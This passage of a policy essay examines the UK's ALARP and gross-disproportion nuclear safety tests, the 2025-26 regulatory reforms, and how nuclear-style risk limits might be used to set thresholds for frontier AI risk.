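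ONR does not accept the calculation as the whole case for refusing a measure or as a justification for an intolerable risk. ONR also disregards whether the operator can afford the measure. By 1992 the NII had found little use for such calculations in assessing designs, because the probabilities of rare accidents were too uncertain and because inspectors tended to raise problems for the designers to solve rather than demand specific equipment that could be priced.

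Economists also object that the gross disproportion test can require safety measures that cost several times their benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as *ALARP—What does it really mean?* explains, supports a measure only if it costs no more than its benefit. In the example, an economist would spend no more than £1.32 million. The usual reply is that the law deliberately favours safety, and that a multiplier gives some protection against underestimating the risk. But a regulator who uses cautious risk estimates and then applies a multiplier of ten may be counting the same uncertainty twice.

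The test's legal basis is also disputed. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, decided 25 years before the Health and Safety at Work Act. According to Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011. One of the judges, Lord Mance, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding, and ONR still applies the test.

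### Do standards only ever tighten?

HSE intended standards to rise as technology improved, and Barnes's benchmark is an example. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued that this had gone too far. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), says that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible.

His main evidence concerns ONR's numerical targets. For each of nine measures of risk, ONR sets a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. The objective for people living near a normally operating plant is 0.02 mSv a year, which corresponds to a 1 in 1 million risk of death. A passenger on a transatlantic flight receives about four times that dose. The average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times that dose each year,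 nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

Defenders say the objectives only mark the point at which inspectors should stop asking for further improvements. Fingleton replied that operators and regulators treat them as targets to meet. He pointed out that the 2006 revision lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger from radiation had barely changed. This is his best evidence of a ratchet, because the regulator itself gave that reason for the change. If targets automatically tighten when performance improves, they no longer depend on how much risk people will tolerate.

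Fingleton's individual cases are more mixed. Inspectors assessing a Japanese-designed reactor questioned the position of the spent fuel pool. One alternative needed a structure 230 metres long. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, but only after considerable delay and expense. The designers also added air filters that reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton called the filters expensive but gave no price, so readers cannot work out whether the cost was grossly disproportionate.

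Tighter nuclear standards can increase other risks. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes rules that require perfectly smooth concrete in underground areas where smoothness serves no purpose. Workers have to grind the concrete down, which exposes them to silica dust, noise and vibration.

Fingleton blamed operators as well as regulators. Many would rather add another safety feature than argue with an inspector. He wanted them to use cost-benefit analysis more often. Alongside a government definition of tolerable risk, he recommended three changes:

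- The government should direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as already ALARP, unless there are strong reasons not to.
- Regulators should revise their numerical targets to match the government's definition and international standards.
- New legislation should replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate.

The direction to ONR would change the law's effect considerably, because the ALARP duty currently covers even broadly acceptable risks. Fingleton said he did not intend to weaken nuclear safety. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex disagree, arguing in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government's programme rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down the safety risks.

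39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations on 13 March 2026, and warns that regulators could become less independent. However, the promised legal definition of gross disproportion would keep a phrase that Fingleton had wanted to drop. The definition could still lower the multipliers, depending on how ministers write it.

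Responsibility for sponsoring ONR moved to the energy department on 1 August (ONR, 2026). Fingleton had considered such a move but made no recommendation, after hearing concerns about placing the regulator under a department that promotes nuclear power. A separate panel under Lord Vallance now meets quarterly to oversee the reforms.

Only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by the end of September, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported by Wangmo. By then, ONR had published a policy stating that "relevant good practice", the established safety measures that inspectors use as a benchmark, is not a legal requirement. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the government aims to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027.

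Fingleton wanted the government to define tolerable risk before the regulators revised their targets. ONR instead consulted on its new Safety Assessment Principles from July to September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). If ministers later settle on a different definition, ONR may have to revise its targets again.

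## Using the method to set limits on AI risk

Researchers have used the nuclear framework mainly to argue that AI developers should state how much risk they will accept. Developers more often set limits on what a model can do. Those limits are easier to test, but they don't specify what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

### From nuclear limits to AI thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries limit risk and cites ONR's limits for the public. It argues that developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, should set risk thresholds too. A company that releases a model may be accepting, say, a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help, even if nobody has calculated the figure.

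Some developers were already using **capability thresholds**, which trigger extra safety measures once a model can do something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues would keep these but derive them from a limit on risk:

1. A company or regulator decides how likely a harm of a given severity may be.
2. Analysts trace the ways in which a model could lead to that harm.
3. They work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.

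The company then tests its models for that level of capability. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, the risk threshold would inform the decision but not settle it. But without a threshold, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

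In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The wording is similar to HSE's for its top region of risk, but companies may define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it, as well as by estimates of risk. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating how likely a catastrophe is.

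*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to make the promise more specific. It recommended "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a developer would act when a model substantially increased a risk rather than wait until the risk was severe. It recommended a wider margin for models whose developers publish the underlying files, because nobody can recall those files, and suggested a threshold for these models about halfway to the ability of a human expert. It also counted large-scale discrimination and economic loss as possible intolerable harms, whereas HSE's figures cover only deaths.

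### What companies and the EU require

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts ONR's limits with AI practice, where developers still mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gives one developer 8 per cent for defining the risk it will tolerate, because the company's framework refers only to AI that could cause "severe public safety risks". Under that framework, a model reaches the weapons threshold when it could guide a non-expert to produce a weapon reliably. A tester can check whether a model has reached this threshold, but it does not show what chance of an attack the company would accept.

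European law is no more specific about numbers. The EU's AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a "high-risk" system be "judged to be acceptable". For the most powerful general-purpose models, it calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. A December 2024 draft of the code of practice for these models asked developers to state when they would stop because they could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level". The final code, published in July 2025, has each developer define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as levels of capability. Regulators can challenge those criteria.

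### Holding AI to nuclear limits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked for much more. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, he called for proof that developers can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements".

That is ten times stricter than HSE's target for a large release of radioactivity. Russell explained his reasoning in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). He started from a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown and argued that the limit for extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples imply a present extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 10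 per cent over a century.

Other estimates are higher. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. Spread evenly, 10 per cent a decade is about 1 per cent a year, or 100 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. HSE put the yearly risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at the same level, 1 in 100.

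Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement, and no record of past events supports it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates as high as 99.99 per cent, the figure given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People also mean different things by "doom", from extinction to the loss of human control over society. An estimate of the risk of extinction would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent a decade to meet HSE's limit for individuals.

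Even then, that limit would be far too loose, because HSE meant it for the few people who live near a plant. If 8 billion people each ran an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. With extinction, nobody would die from it in most years and then everyone would die at once, rather than 800,000 people dying every year.

HSE faced a small version of this problem when it advised on building near chemical plants. A new supermarket adds very little to any one shopper's risk, but an accident could kill everyone in the shop. HSE therefore treated a shop holding 100 people as equivalent to ten houses, whose residents would be home most of the time.

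A limit on societal risk is the better starting point. For 8 billion deaths, the line that government advisers based on Canvey Island gives

*F* = 0.1 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 billion a year.

| Limit | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year if everyone is at risk | How far 1 per cent a year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 times |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10,000 times |
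| Russell's limit for losing control | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million times |
| Canvey line, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 80 billion | 0.1 | 800 million times |

The advisers never meant the line to apply to death tolls this large. They drew it to judge the danger that ports, roads and railways posed to local communities, and could not decide what level of risk would be intolerable for Britain as a whole. They started from an accident killing 500 people, and 8 billion deaths would be 16 million times as many.

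The result also depends heavily on the slope of the line. A steeper slope allows for people's aversion to large disasters. If an accident ten times as deadly had to be a hundred times less likely, rather than ten times less likely, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 1.3 billion billion. The starting point matters too. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the Swiss limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people at a fixed installation is 100,000 times stricter than the British limit for transporting dangerous substances.

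Nobody could show that an AI system met a limit of 1 in 80 billion. Russell's figure, 1 in 100 million, is 800 times looser, and its basis is easier to understand. A column by Tanit Koch compares it with the risk of extinction from an asteroid, a natural danger that people already live with. But that comparison doesn't explain how anyone would estimate the AI risk.

### Estimating risk without a failure record

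Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past AI incidents to learn from, and that researchers don't understand well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

It would help if developers collected more data by recording near misses and small harms, which are more common than disasters. HSE settled for an upper bound on the risk from serious human error. Raman and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the limit for AI with the top of the estimated range instead of the middle. If analysts put the yearly chance of some harm at 1 in 100,000, but their range ran up to 1 in 5,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would delay the release until better evidence had narrowed the range.

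This rule rewards companies for claiming more certainty than they have. A regulator could check the estimates itself or require outside assessors. It could also divide each estimate among several experts. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate experts estimate how much a model helps with each stage, from the first idea to the release of the agent, so that no one assessor can easily sway the overall estimate.

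Deliberate misuse is harder to estimate than accidental failure. In its pump example, HSE multiplied the chances of two independent failures, but an attacker looks for a single weakness that defeats both defences. An attacker can also keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of independent attempts, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through. HSE admitted that nobody could be certain they had ruled out deliberate interference, and ONR now judges security threats qualitatively.

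These difficulties are the best argument for capability limits. A company can test whether a model gives expert help with a weapon without knowing how many terrorists would use it. Raman and colleagues propose sometimes disregarding a model's safeguards in such tests, because users can get around almost all of them.

A capability limit can still be badly wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies mostly consider whether a capability could cause great harm and neglect how likely it is to do so. The limit may be too strict if few attackers could use the capability or society has good defences against it. Whoever sets the limit is judging risk anyway, and stating a risk threshold lets other people examine that judgement.

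### Harm and benefit beyond a neighbourhood

American nuclear regulators consider individual risk within 1 mile of a plant and societal risk within 50 miles. AI models have no equivalent area, because companies offer them worldwide and a cyberattack can reach any connected system. Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk limit may have to cover the whole world.

A limit on AI risk might count only harm that occurs within 12 months, which suits a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. It might also cover only direct harm, which would include attacks by malicious users but not the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

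Another problem is adding up the risk from many developers, which HSE faced with a growing number of reactors. AI companies often consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, each new model can look fairly harmless while the total risk keeps rising. If each model increased the risk by 10 per cent and then became the baseline for the next, ten releases would multiply the risk by 2.6.

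Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. They also suggest comparing models with standard tools such as internet searches. A fixed baseline like this would prevent the drift, but it would not cap the total.

The benefits of AI are as hard to measure as the risks, and some groups benefit more than others. Shipping regulators have tried to use aviation's revenue and safety record to calculate how much benefit justifies one expected death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would leave out many of the benefits of scientific discoveries. A figure for total benefit would also hide the fact that people who never use a model may share the risk of a catastrophe with its developer's shareholders.

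HSE's limit for individuals partly deals with such unfairness, since an operator cannot justify exceeding it by citing benefits to other people. A regulator can also set stricter limits for some groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could do the same for people who cannot avoid an AI system, such as welfare claimants whose cases the system decides. That would limit their risk but would not give them a larger share of the benefits. How to share the benefits is for elected governments to decide.

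### Reducing a risk that nobody can price

The ALARP calculation needs a value for the harm prevented, and there is no agreed value for a global catastrophe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss this problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may go ahead once further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

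The calculation does not work if the loss is infinite, because no finite cost is then disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer can never stop adding precautions. At HSE's 1992 minimum of £660,000 per death, the loss of 8 billion lives comes to about £5,300 trillion, so a measure that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth about £53 million. At a tenth of that value per death, the measure would still be worth £5.3 million.

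These figures leave out future generations, but they suggest that a developer should spend a good deal on safety even if people disagree widely about the value. The developer would have more difficulty showing that a measure reduced the risk by 1 in 100 million at all.

ALARP can still require developers to reduce risk when the numbers are this poor. Feakins and colleagues describe a sequence in which developers remove a hazard if they can, reduce it if they cannot, and then record what remains and who accepts it. In their example, a developer cannot remove everything about weapons from the vast amount of text a model learns from, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this sometimes fails, and adds further safeguards.

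Existing safety cases for AI have been criticised because most concentrate on the finished model. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. An inspector who examined an AI developer's decisions in the same way would not need to calculate the chance of a disaster before asking why the developer had left out a cheap and well-known precaution.

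ALARP cannot replace an upper limit. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still have a model that is far too dangerous. Without an upper limit, the developer could claim it had done everything practicable and release the model anyway.

### Who should set the limit

Companies have some good arguments for setting their own limits. They know their models best and can revise a threshold quickly when a new capability appears. Koessler and colleagues encouraged them to start experimenting at once, because their decisions already involve accepting some risk. A regulator would need considerable expertise to check a company's estimates.

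Companies also have strong reasons to set the limits too high. Russell told Whitworth that the head of one large AI company privately described an arms race that no single firm could leave. The executive thought that only government regulation could stop it, and that governments would probably not act until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue from democratic principle. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped invent risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 per person a year, the same as HSE's limit. He held that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept.

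Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have taken over that decision. In their view, the companies use a supposed race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify looser standards, especially for military AI. Russell takes the danger of extinction seriously and wants much stricter standards because of it. But he too wants governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as he told NDTV.

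Public bodies may move too slowly, and a limit in one country does little to stop a developer in another. Ministers who want the economic benefits of AI may also prefer a loose limit. But a public body has to defend its choice to people who bear the risk, and a company does not. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

Governments could sensibly set the upper limits on risk, while companies propose capability thresholds and show a regulator how these keep the risk below the limits. Raman and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that governments set acceptable levels of harm and developers make sure their models do not exceed them.

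For harms that cross borders, several governments would have to agree on the limit. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In April 2025, Khlaaf and West wrote that global efforts had still not produced an agreed level of acceptable risk.
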